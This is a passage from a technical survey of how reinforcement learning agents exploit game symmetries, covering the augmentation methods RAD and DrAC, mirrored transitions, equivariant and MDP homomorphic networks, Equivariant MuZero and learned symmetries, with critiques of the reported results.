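Laskin and colleagues' method, RAD, alters the images an agent learns from but leaves the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. They tried ten kinds of alteration, including random crops, colour changes, left-right flips and rotations by a random multiple of 90 degrees. RAD alters all frames in a stack the same way, so the agent can still see how things move, and it doesn't change the recorded action.

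"Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data" tested its method, RAD, on three Procgen games. In BigFish the player eats smaller fish, StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooting game, and in Jumper the player must find a way through a platform world. The agents trained on 100 or 200 levels with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and then played unseen levels. The table gives average test scores over three runs.

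| Game and training levels | No alteration | Flip | Rotate | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish, 100 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| BigFish, 200 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| StarPilot, 100 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 20.3 |
| StarPilot, 200 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 24.3 |
| Jumper, 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Jumper, 200 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Cropping raised the score in BigFish and StarPilot, where a small shift leaves the correct button unchanged. Rotation lowered it in four of the six rows and raised it in only one. Flipping had mixed effects, and its small gain in StarPilot with 200 levels is well within the standard deviation of 3.9.

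This pattern fits the argument about wrong labels, but the test levels had the usual orientation. The scores therefore measure how much the altered pictures disturbed ordinary play, not how well the agents would play mirrored or rotated levels. By the same argument, flipping the pictures without changing the actions should make agents worse on those levels.

The gain from cropping seems to come from shifting the picture, not from hiding part of it. Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately on a simulated walking robot. Moving the whole picture within a larger frame clearly helped, while blacking out a random border did little.

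### DrAC's objection and its two penalties

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that flipping an observation reverses the rewards for left and right. Their second objection to RAD applies even to harmless alterations such as a change of colour.

PPO collects some play and then updates the network several times on the same data. To correct for changes in the policy since the data came in, it weights each action by the ratio

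π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Before the first update the two policies are the same, so the ratio should be 1. RAD puts the altered picture f(s) in the numerator but leaves the original in the denominator. If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.8 in the original picture and 0.2 in the altered one, the ratio starts at 0.25, although the policy hasn't changed.

Their own method, DrAC, computes the usual PPO objective from the original pictures only. It uses the altered pictures in two penalties:

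G_π = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π(a | f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

The first penalty is zero when the policy gives the same probabilities for both pictures, and the second is zero when the two values are equal. Training maximises the PPO objective minus 0.1 times the sum of the penalties. The gradients flow only through the terms for the altered picture, so the penalties pull its probabilities and value towards those of the original.

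Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. On unseen levels, with scores scaled so that plain PPO averages 100, RAD averaged 131 and DrAC 138, each using its best alteration for each game. DrAC averaged 127 with only its policy penalty and 115 with only its value penalty. The experimenters picked the best alteration by its results on the test levels, which inflates the scores of both methods. However, a version of DrAC that chose alterations by the returns during training averaged 140.

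The gap between RAD and DrAC was modest overall but large for some alterations. With greyscale pictures or random colour filters, RAD scored far below plain PPO in three games where DrAC matched or beat PPO. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an even larger difference with random crops. On unseen levels of six games, RAD averaged 0.46 times the PPO score and DrAC 1.52 times. They attribute this to the kind of crop, which they took from Raileanu and colleagues, who had found that it made RAD work better on Procgen. So it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the method rather than the implementation.

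### Why these penalties are wrong for mirroring

Both penalties demand invariance. That is right for the value of a mirrored state but wrong for its actions. Suppose an agent has learned the game properly and goes left with probability 0.9 in s and right with probability 0.9 in its mirror image. Its policy penalty is

0.9 log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

An agent that goes left with probability 0.9 in both pictures has a policy penalty of zero, although it nearly always fails in one of them.

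The theory of Raileanu and colleagues covers only alterations that preserve both the value and the policy. Colour changes and small shifts qualify, but flips don't in a game with left and right buttons. Their experiments still included flips and rotations.

Each of these was the best alteration in one game. Rotation was best in CaveFlyer, and this exception makes sense because the player steers a spaceship that turns and moves along its own heading. "Turn left" stays correct when the whole picture rotates, so the policy needs to be invariant to rotation. Flipping was best in BossFight, but the same explanation doesn't work there because the player has to dodge sideways. The flips may have kept the network from memorising details of the 200 levels.

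### Transforming the whole transition

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from transitions. A transition (s, a, r, s′) records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A correct mirrored copy has to describe something that could happen in the game. By the two symmetry conditions, taking the transformed action in the transformed state can lead to the transformed next state, with the same probability and the same reward as in the original. The correct copy is therefore

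(gs, ga, r, gs′)

RAD's flipped copy amounts to (gs, a, r, gs′). In the last move of the nine-square level, the character stands in the top left corner and moves right onto the key for a reward of 1. In the mirrored level, it stands in the top right corner with the key to its left. RAD's copy still has the action "right", so it records a reward of 1 for pushing against the edge, when it should record that reward for moving left.

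An algorithm that learns Q-values can use the correct copy like any other transition. The target for Q(gs, ga) is

r + γ max Q(gs′, a′)

which is what the agent would have computed had it played the mirrored level itself. AlphaGo Zero's training followed the same principle when it transformed each position together with its move probabilities.

DrAC's value penalty can stay as it is, but its policy penalty must compare π(a | s) with π(ga | gs). The well-trained agent above then has a penalty of zero. In *Reflex*, Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add penalties of this form to PPO for simulated robots that receive their joint angles and speeds as numbers. They gradually reduce the penalties' weight to zero during training, so symmetry guides early learning without restricting the final policy. They report faster learning and higher final returns than with the standard algorithms.

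Mirrored transitions suit algorithms that learn only from fresh play less well, because the agent never played the mirrored moves and its current policy might rarely choose them. The mismatch disappears if the policy is already equivariant, since it then chooses ga in gs as often as a in s. Mirroring also takes extra computation. *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot with a depth camera, adds mirrored trajectories to PPO's data. It notes that each mirrored picture would normally have to go through the network again, along with a mirrored copy of the network's memory.

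### When do the extra data help?

*Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2023) covers altered copies of transitions that still obey the rules of the task. In the simplest task, an agent moves around a square and must reach a goal within 100 steps. One kind of copy rotates the agent, the goal and the action by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another moves the agent to a random place and recalculates the reward. The program stores real and altered transitions separately and draws on both for each update, so the experimenters can control how much of each the agent learns from.

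Researchers compared agents that doubled their data by adding altered copies of recorded transitions with agents that doubled it by playing more. In the navigation task, over 50 runs, both kinds of altered data led to faster learning than the same amount of extra play. Copies that moved the agent to random places worked nearly as well as eight times as much play. The benefit was smaller in four simulated robot-arm tasks, where the copies changed only the goal. Adding them was better than having no extra data, but extra play was generally as good or better.

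The altered data could help by covering more situations or by containing more successes. To separate these effects, Corrado and Hanna made altered copies that never included a success. In three of the four arm tasks, these copies worked as well as unrestricted ones, so wider coverage explained the gain. They helped less in the fourth arm task and the navigation task. In some tasks, a large share of successful copies slowed learning.

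An agent in Simple Zelda also lacks coverage, since it never encounters a key on the right. In separate experiments, Corrado and Hanna trained robot arms on goals from one quarter of the possible area and tested them on all of it. Wider coverage again improved the results. In the navigation part of these experiments, agents trained with rotated copies succeeded 100% of the time. If their training goals also came from one quarter of the square, we should expect this, because rotating that quarter by 90, 180 and 270 degrees covers the rest of the square.

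Reusing the same altered copies too often can ruin the benefit. In one task, where a robot arm has to pick up an object and move it to a goal, agents learned nothing at 0.5 updates per altered transition but could reach 100% success at 0.0625. The proportion of altered data in each update was the same, but the second group drew on eight times as many different copies. Symmetries limit how many different copies are available, since a reflection gives only one per transition and the full symmetry of a square gives seven.

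These agents received a few numbers instead of pictures and chose from a continuous range of actions. Corrado and Hanna warn that the results may differ for agents that receive images or choose between separate actions, such as button presses.

Their work with other simulated robots shows how easily a symmetry can fail unnoticed. In a standard two-legged walker, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, probably because of a typo. They had to fix the simulator before mirrored data would be correct. In a four-legged robot called Ant, swapping the front and back legs turns a step forwards into a step backwards. The motion is still possible, but the reward for moving forwards changes sign, so copying the old reward would teach the robot to walk the wrong way.

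### Random crops when the character is already centred

Random crops teach an agent to ignore small shifts of the picture. An agent with a centred view doesn't need to learn this, because the character is always in the same place, and the crops remove that advantage by moving the character off centre.

Raileanu and colleagues padded a 64 by 64 picture with 12 pixels on each side, then cropped it back to its original size at a random position. If the picture shows five by five tiles around the character, each tile is about 13 pixels wide, so a shift of 12 pixels can put an enemy where the character normally stands. The network then has to locate the character before it can locate anything else, which the real game never requires. The largest diagonal shift also removes about a third of the picture, which matters more when the view is already small.

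For this reason, Ko and Ok left random crops out of their tests on Procgen games with a centred view, saying that crops could make the character hard to find. They didn't measure the harm, but results from Raileanu and colleagues offer some indirect support. In their tests, cropping was the best of eight alterations in all six games where Ko and Ok used crops. In the five games where Ko and Ok left crops out but tested colour changes (CoinRun, Ninja, Climber, Jumper and FruitBot), cropping was best only in FruitBot, and a colour change was best in the other four. Jumper is also the game in which Laskin and colleagues found no gain from crops. They attribute that to its unfamiliar layouts and the agent's lack of memory, so the centred view is not the only possible cause.

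### Augmented data or a symmetric network?

Augmentation doesn't guarantee that a network will respect the symmetry, and the network can later lose what it learned. When Ko and Ok stopped using random crops after 5 million of 25 million training steps in the game Chaser, the policy's outputs for original and cropped images drifted apart again. This can't happen in a network with the symmetry built in.

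*MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both approaches on mirrored tasks. Its simulated robot arms learn by imitating 200 demonstrations instead of by trial and error. All the demonstrations take place on one side of the table, and the test puts the objects on the other side. Augmentation mirrors the camera pictures, the arm's position and its movements together. The results table covers two tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and putting a pod into a coffee machine. It gives success rates on the original side and, after the arrow, on the mirrored side.

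| Network and training | Square nut | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric network, no mirrored data | 92% → 0% | 69% → 0% |
| Symmetric network, mirrored data | 90% → 54% | 67% → 26% |
| Ordinary network, mirrored data | 86% → 46% | 66% → 21% |
| Symmetric network, mirrored data and random overlays | 92% → 64% | 72% → 28% |
| Ordinary network, mirrored data and random overlays | 83% → 79% | 66% → 35% |

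Random overlays blend other images into the training pictures so that the network relies less on the exact appearance of the scene. When the ordinary network also started from weights trained on photographs, its result with the nut rose to 93% on the mirrored side, close to its 95% on the original side. Its result in the coffee task stayed at 33%.

The overlays probably helped because a flipped picture isn't quite a picture of the mirrored scene. The robot's wrist sticks out to one side, and flipping the picture moves it to the other side, but the real wrist stays where it is. Flipped game pictures have the same problem, since they show keys and score digits backwards.

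The symmetric network's 0% success rate is surprising. Zhuang and colleagues attribute it to the random noise their method adds each time it refines a planned movement. But this noise is as likely to push left as right, so it shouldn't change the success rate over many attempts. Mirrored data also shouldn't make much difference to an exactly symmetric network, yet training on it raised this network's success rate from 0% to 54%. The network as built may not have been exactly symmetric, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about networks that are.

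*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which small networks classified points in a plane by a pattern that repeats around a circle. One network had the symmetry built in by averaging its outputs over all the rotations that preserve the pattern. When an ordinary network was trained on copies of the data rotated in the same ways and also averaged over those rotations during testing, it matched the symmetric network exactly. Without the averaging, it failed to reach 80% accuracy where the symmetric network succeeded.

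The match was exact because the augmented network's outputs were averaged in training too, so averaging them in the test made it the same model. Without averaging, the test used single outputs, which training had never required to be correct on their own. Ordinary augmentation trains on each copy separately, so this failure is weak evidence against it. Adly has more confidence in another result, that averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than imposing no symmetry. The task involved no actions, but the result is consistent with the argument against making a policy invariant to flips.

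How closely the training copies must be spaced depends on the symmetry. *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026) tests robots on drawing letters at different angles after training them on copies rotated in steps of 5 to 90 degrees. Smaller steps gave better results, and with large steps, errors grew as the test angle got further from the nearest training angle. A game on a square grid is easier because each level has only eight rotated and mirrored versions, with no angles in between. In Simple Zelda, correctly mirrored copies of the training levels would probably cover the whole test set. An agent trained on them should do well, but the test would no longer be zero-shot.

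## Can the symmetry be built into the network or learned by it?

Training on mirrored copies encourages a network to treat a level and its mirror image alike, but doesn't guarantee it. A designer who knows the symmetry in advance can instead constrain the weights so that the network keeps the symmetry whatever values they take. Such a network can't learn "always go left" because it can't represent that policy.

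Van der Pol and colleagues call these MDP homomorphic networks. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a game by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A homomorphism maps the MDP onto a smaller one by merging equivalent pairs of state and action. What the network learns about one pair then applies to the others merged with it.

### Averaging the weights of one layer

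Leaving out constant terms, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Let L be the matrix that transforms the input and K the matrix that makes the matching change to the output. The layer is equivariant if, for every transformation,

K W = W L

so that it makes no difference whether we transform the input first or the output afterwards. Van der Pol and colleagues turn any matrix into one with this property by averaging:

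S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K⁻¹ W L

The sum runs over every transformation in the set G, including the one that changes nothing, and |G| is the number of transformations. Each term transforms the input, applies the layer and undoes the transformation on the output.

The smallest useful case has two inputs and two outputs. One input is 1 if the key is on the left, the other is 1 if it is on the right, and the outputs are scores for moving left and right. Mirroring swaps the two inputs and the two outputs. So we start from the matrix on the left, swap its columns and its rows to get the one in the middle, and average the two:

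```
a  b        d  c        (a+d)/2  (b+c)/2
c  d        b  a        (b+c)/2  (a+d)/2
```

Suppose a is 2, b is 1, and c and d are 0. The original layer gives "left" the higher score wherever the key is, with "left" at 2 and "right" at 0 for a key on the left, and 1 and 0 for a key on the right. After averaging, the diagonal weights are 1 and the others are 0.5, so the move toward the key scores 1 and the move away from it scores 0.5, whichever side the key is on.

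Averaging makes the layer consistent, but not necessarily correct. If b and c had been the larger weights, the averaged layer would make the agent walk away from the key whichever side the key was on. Training still has to find good values, but for only two numbers instead of four.

The same method works for larger layers and more transformations. Transforming the averaged matrix again only reorders the terms of the sum, so the result still satisfies the condition. Averaging leaves a matrix that already satisfies the condition unchanged, so the method doesn't exclude any equivariant layer. In practice, van der Pol and colleagues apply this averaging to many random matrices and extract a minimal set of building blocks from the results. Training then adjusts only how much of each block the layer contains.

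This removes the fault that kept the agent in the earlier five-cell game from learning about keys on the right. The layer has a single output u, and the agent tends to go left when u is positive, so mirroring must change the sign of u. This requires w₅ = −w₁, w₄ = −w₂ and w₃ = 0. The table starts from the averaged version of the old weights and repeats the two games in which the agent happens to go left.

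| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ (character) | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, averaged | 0.100 | −0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.100 |
| After a game with the key in cell 1 | 0.575 | −0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.575 |
| After a game with the key in cell 2 | 0.575 | 0.312 | 0 | −0.312 | −0.575 |

The agent has never seen the key in cell 5, but when the key is there, it now goes right with 64% probability. After the same two games, the ordinary layer went left with 69% probability. The weight on the character's own cell, which used to grow fastest, has to stay at 0 because that cell is its own mirror image.

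### From one layer to a whole network

Equivariant layers can be stacked if each layer is designed for an input that changes in the same way as the previous layer's output. The functions between layers act on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after applying them gives the same result. For the output that estimates the value of a state, K is 1, and two weights a and b leading to it both become (a+b)/2, so the estimate is the same for a state and its mirror image.

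An equivariant convolutional layer makes rotated copies of each filter from one set of learned weights, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer has to learn a separate filter for each orientation. A filter that has learned to detect a key to the left of the character therefore comes with copies that detect a key above, to the right and below. If the picture is rotated by 90 degrees, the copies' output grids rotate too and swap places in a fixed order.

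The guarantee covers a picture and its exact mirror image. A mirrored level drawn by the game differs slightly from that exact image, because the game still draws each key the usual way round. This problem doesn't arise if the input is a plain map of which tile is where.

### Faster learning in CartPole, a grid and Pong

Van der Pol and colleagues tested their networks on three tasks. The first was CartPole, the pole-balancing task described earlier, which has a mirror symmetry. The second was a seven-by-seven grid with wraparound edges, where the agent chases prey that usually stands still, and the symmetries are quarter turns. The third was Pong, where flipping the picture from top to bottom swaps the up and down actions.

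In all three tasks, the symmetric networks learned faster than ordinary ones with a comparable number of trainable weights. The experimenters ran each condition 25 times in CartPole, 20 in the grid and 15 in Pong. They also built networks from random building blocks, and from blocks chosen to exclude the symmetric ones. Both learned more slowly than the symmetric networks, so the gain comes from the symmetry and not the unusual construction. In Pong, the symmetric network also learned faster than two versions of data augmentation. One flipped states and actions at random, and the other averaged the network's outputs for the original and flipped images.

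The Pong curves stop at 15 million frames, which van der Pol and colleagues chose to highlight the early difference. Training usually lasts 50 to 200 million frames, so we can't tell whether the ordinary network would have caught up. The advantage was much smaller in Breakout.

These results are about learning speed. The experimenters didn't train an agent in some orientations and test it in others. In the grid world, the prey starts in a random place, so training covers every direction. An ordinary agent may need more practice but should still learn to chase prey on any side.

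Every layer of the CartPole and grid networks is symmetric, so a network that plays well in one orientation is guaranteed to play equally well in the others. The best Pong network has no such guarantee because only its convolutional layers are symmetric. The ordinary layers on top of them can still learn to respond differently to the upper and lower halves of the screen. Van der Pol and colleagues suggest that such layers may have cancelled some of the benefit of symmetry in Breakout.

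### Testing trained agents on rotated mazes

Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020), in *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing new orientations. They trained an ordinary and a symmetric network on the Atari game Ms Pacman, then rotated the screen and retrained only the last layer. The table gives the average reward over 200 games, with five runs per network.

| Screen | Ordinary network | Symmetric network |
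|---|---|---|
| Original | 129 | 125 |
| Turned by 90° | 49 | 99 |
| Turned by 180° | 53 | 104 |
| Turned by 270° | 51 | 98 |

The symmetric network kept about 80% of its score and the ordinary one about 40%. Because of the retraining, the experiment measures whether the features from the earlier layers are still useful after a rotation, not zero-shot performance. Only the picture was rotated, not the level, so the correct buttons stayed the same. In the symmetric network, a rotation only reorders the features, so the last layer could in principle regain the full score by reordering its weights. The remaining 20% loss may mean that the retraining was too short.

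Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) tested this directly in *Equivariant MuZero*. MuZero is a program that learns a model of a game and searches through imagined continuations before each move. They trained agents on five mazes of a small Pac-Man-like game, then had them play the same mazes turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, without further training. Because the level itself was turned, the agents had to relabel their moves.

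Their symmetric version works as follows:

1. The program makes four copies of the map, one for each quarter turn.
2. The same encoder network turns each copy into a block of numbers. Turning the maze changes only the order of the four blocks.
3. The policy network gives move probabilities for each block. The program turns these back to the original orientation and averages them.
4. The value network receives the sum of the four blocks, which is the same in any order.

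For example, the four copies might give the move "up" probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which average to 0.5. In the turned maze, the corresponding move gets the same four numbers in a different order, so the average is again 0.5. Deac and colleagues also prove that if all the parts are equivariant, the moves chosen by the search are too. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero's random transformations made its search treat rotated and mirrored positions alike only on average.

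The symmetric agent earned the same average reward on the turned mazes as on the mazes it had trained on, while the standard MuZero agent's reward dropped significantly. The standard agent's reward also dropped on entirely new mazes, where the symmetric agent held up better. The paper shows these rewards only in a chart, without stating the numbers.

Deac and colleagues then replaced single parts of the symmetric agent with ordinary ones. The agent did about as well as before with an ordinary policy network, but fell to the level of standard MuZero with an ordinary encoder. The symmetric encoder was evidently essential, since symmetry in the agent's later parts could not make up for its absence.

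The differences between the agents shrank when all of them trained on 100 or more mazes, at least 20 times as many as before. A hundred varied mazes probably contain most local patterns in several orientations, so an ordinary network has a chance to learn each orientation separately. A large number of levels would not have helped in Simple Zelda, where all 1,190 training levels had the key on the left. Building in the symmetry is therefore most useful when there are few training levels or when they all share the same bias.

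In Chaser, a Procgen game with similar rules but larger mazes and more buttons, the agents trained on 500 mazes. Because the controls were more complicated, the researchers did not build symmetry into the policy network. The resulting agent was only partly symmetric but still did better than the others.

### When only part of the game is symmetric

Rotating these mazes doesn't change the task. In a game that is only partly symmetric, though, a symmetric network has to give the same answer for situations that differ. Chang and colleagues describe this as learning an averaged game. Suppose a coin on the left is worth 1 point and its mirror image on the right is worth 0.8. A network that can't distinguish them learns a value of 0.9 for both, which is off by 0.1 each time.

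As noted earlier, errors like this spread to other states, but there is a limit to how large they can grow. Let δ be the largest error that the averaging causes in a single step, and let the gap be the largest difference between the true Q-values and those of the averaged game. The gap can't be larger than the new error plus the discounted gap from the next state:

gap ≤ δ + γ × gap

gap ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

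With γ = 0.99 and a reward mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. The error reaches 10 only if the agent encounters the mismatch at every step, so that the errors add up as 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 and so on. If the agent encounters it only once, ten moves from now, the error is about 0.09. The bound therefore gives the size of the worst-case error but not how often it occurs.

For walls, the bound is too loose to be useful. If the rewards match but the consequences of an action don't, the one-step error can be as large as

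δ = 2 γ V_max ε

Here V_max is the largest possible value of a state, and ε measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an obstacle blocks a move in one of four orientations. In that orientation, the character stays where it is in the real game, but in the averaged game it stays with a probability of 25% and moves with a probability of 75%, so ε is 0.75. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, δ is 148.5 and the bound is 14,850. Two values in such a game can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is too loose to be useful here, and we need experiments to find out how much harm an obstacle does.

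### Switching between a symmetric and an ordinary network

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to train a symmetric and an ordinary network side by side and to use the ordinary one only where the symmetry fails. The agent has to find those places itself:

1. Two further networks learn to predict the next state from recorded moves. One must obey the symmetry and the other need not.
2. The program compares their predictions. On open ground they agree. At the obstacle above, the symmetric predictor can only learn the average, while the ordinary one learns that the character stays put, so they disagree by 0.75.
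3. The program labels a pair of state and action as broken if the disagreement is unusually large, for instance more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.
4. A switch network learns to predict these labels, and its output λ decides which Q-value the agent uses:

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ) Q_symmetric(s, a) + λ Q_ordinary(s, a)

The agent uses only λ = 0 or λ = 1. If the switch detects every broken pair, the error bound falls to zero. Otherwise, the bound is determined by the largest error among the pairs it missed.

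The test used a 15 by 15 grid, in which the agent got 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 at every other step. The agent observed only its own coordinates and those of the goal. The experimenters placed up to 40 fixed obstacles in the grid, covering up to 18% of the squares, and trained each agent for 100,000 steps in five runs.

Without obstacles, the switch stayed close to 0 and the agent did as well as a strictly symmetric one. As obstacles were added, the strictly symmetric agent got worse much faster than the others. Two existing methods that loosen the symmetry everywhere were only slightly better than an ordinary network. The agent with the switch did best at every number of obstacles, and its lead grew as the symmetry broke down further. It also led when half of the obstacles became passable with a 0.5-point penalty, and when 35% of moves did not go as intended. Chang and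 colleagues report these results as learning curves.

The agents had some help with the hardest layouts, those with 30 and 40 obstacles. The cut-off for "unusually large" was set differently for these than for the others, so the settings reflected how badly the symmetry was broken. Chang and colleagues found in two robot tasks that a rough idea of how badly it was broken was enough.

Each agent trained and played with the same obstacles, so the experiment didn't test a rotated level, and it isn't clear that the switch would help with one. If the whole layout rotated, the ordinary network would still act as if the obstacles were in their old places. The symmetry fails in this grid only because the input leaves out the obstacles. An agent that receives the full map, like the one Deac and colleagues tested, can treat the obstacles as part of the state and keep the symmetry everywhere.

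### Learning the transformation and the relabelling

All these designs require someone to write down how states and actions change together. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes GCR-RL, a method intended to learn this during training.

Its network turns each picture into a list of features and then into Q-values. GCR-RL adds several learnable transformations T of the features, each paired with a learnable relabelling Π of the actions. Π is a table of numbers between 0 and 1 in which every row and column adds up to 1. Early in training it can be a blend, matching "left" half with "left" and half with "right", and it gradually approaches a definite exchange. Training tries to keep this sum small:

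Σ (Q(s, a) − relabelled Q(Ts, a))²

In the nine-square level, the Q-values for up, right, down and left were 0.81, 0.656, 0.729 and 0.729. In its mirror image, they were 0.81, 0.729, 0.729 and 0.656. If T corresponds to mirroring and Π swaps left and right, the two lists match and the sum of their squared differences is zero. Without the swap, the sum is 2 × 0.073², or about 0.011.

A transformation that changes nothing also makes the sum zero, so the method adds further penalties that push the transformations to differ from one another and to behave like a set of real symmetries. For example, applying one several times should lead back to the start, as four quarter turns do. Even so, T acts on the network's internal features, not on the picture, so nothing ties it directly to a rotation of the level. The paper proves that the method can recover a true symmetry, but only if one exists and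 the network is flexible enough to express it.

The second part of GCR-RL, which is unrelated to rotation, collects comparisons between states, drops any that would form a cycle (A better than B, B better than C, C better than A), and adjusts the values to fit the rest.

One of the test games, RotMirror-Grid, is a 19-by-19 grid with obstacles and a goal. The program rotates or mirrors the grid at random for every game. The table gives the final returns with 95% intervals, and higher returns are better. Rainbow is a strengthened version of the Atari learner described at the start, and DrQ-v2 trains on randomly shifted pictures.

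| Agent | Final return |
|---|---|
| GCR-RL, complete | −136.7 ± 7.1 |
| GCR-RL without action relabelling | −139.8 ± 8.2 |
| GCR-RL, symmetry part only | −144.3 ± 5.2 |
| GCR-RL, ordering part only | −153.2 ± 10.1 |
| DrQ-v2 | −164.6 ± 8.1 |
| Rainbow | −190.3 ± 18.9 |

The complete method clearly beat the two standard learners. But it did only 3.1 points worse without relabelling, a difference well within the intervals, even though relabelling should matter on a mirrored grid. T may be so flexible that, without relabelling, it learns changes to the features that don't change the best action. If so, much of the benefit came from smoother value estimates and not from a learned symmetry. The figures for learning speed don't help test this explanation, because they show Rainbow reaching the target score after nine steps even though it finished last.

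RotMirror-Grid also doesn't test unseen orientations, because the agents train in every orientation. The flipped-Atari test mentioned earlier was meant to do that, on Pong, Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. The appendix describes this test, but neither it nor the main results table gives separate scores for the flipped frames, so we don't know whether the learned relabelling worked on them.

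The scores on the normal games suggest that the agents had not learned to play well even without the flip. GCR-RL averaged 3.2 points in Breakout, while pixel agents in other studies reached about 400. In Pong and Freeway, the player only moves up and down, so a left-right flip requires no relabelling of actions, and only the other three games would have tested relabelling.

GCR-RL probably could not have learned mirroring in Simple Zelda, because training gave no information about keys on the right. A designer can supply that knowledge, but an agent that learns its symmetries has to get it from play. The same limit probably applies to the method in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023), which trains a policy together with a map onto a smaller, equivalent task. The paper reports better and faster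 learning in simulated control tasks with continuous movements.

### What the symmetry costs

The symmetry of a game on a square grid takes only a few lines of code to write down, but finding the symmetries of other games can be difficult. Van der Pol and colleagues cite a proof that computing a game's symmetries exactly, even when all the rules are known, is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and links have the same structure. Small visual details can also break a symmetry. They had to remove two decorative blocks from the bottom corners of the Breakout screen before they could use the game's mirror symmetry.

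Symmetric networks need fewer weights but not always less computation. In the game Snake, which has all eight symmetries of the square, Mondal and colleagues' network had 90% fewer weights than the ordinary one and earned 30% more reward after 3,000 games. They describe the extra computation as negligible. Deac and colleagues' encoder has to process four copies of every map. The switching method needs more computation because it has two sets of value networks, two predictors and the switch itself. In the grid experiment, the predictors took 20 training steps for every update of the agent. Chang and colleagues name the longer training time as the method's main limitation, and they have not yet tested it on images.

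Building in a symmetry that the task breaks can hurt an agent more than building in none. Chang and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach positions at any angle, a task in which collisions and joint limits break the symmetry in many places. The strictly symmetric agents became unstable or failed, while the agent with the switch learned the task. With a swimming robot, where the symmetry was nearly exact, the strictly symmetric agent did slightly better than the one with the switch. When something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, the switch uses the ordinary network nearly all the time and brings little benefit.

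A designer can also build in only the symmetries that a game has. For a platform game, the network can respect left-right mirroring but not quarter turns. Mondal and colleagues took a similar approach to Ms Pacman, where the whole maze has only left-right symmetry but a short stretch of corridor looks much the same in any direction. Their main network for this game treated all eight rotated and mirrored versions of a small patch alike. For the whole screen, it did this only with the left-right mirror image. It had 34% fewer weights than the ordinary network and learned slightly faster at first, but after enough training the two did equally well.
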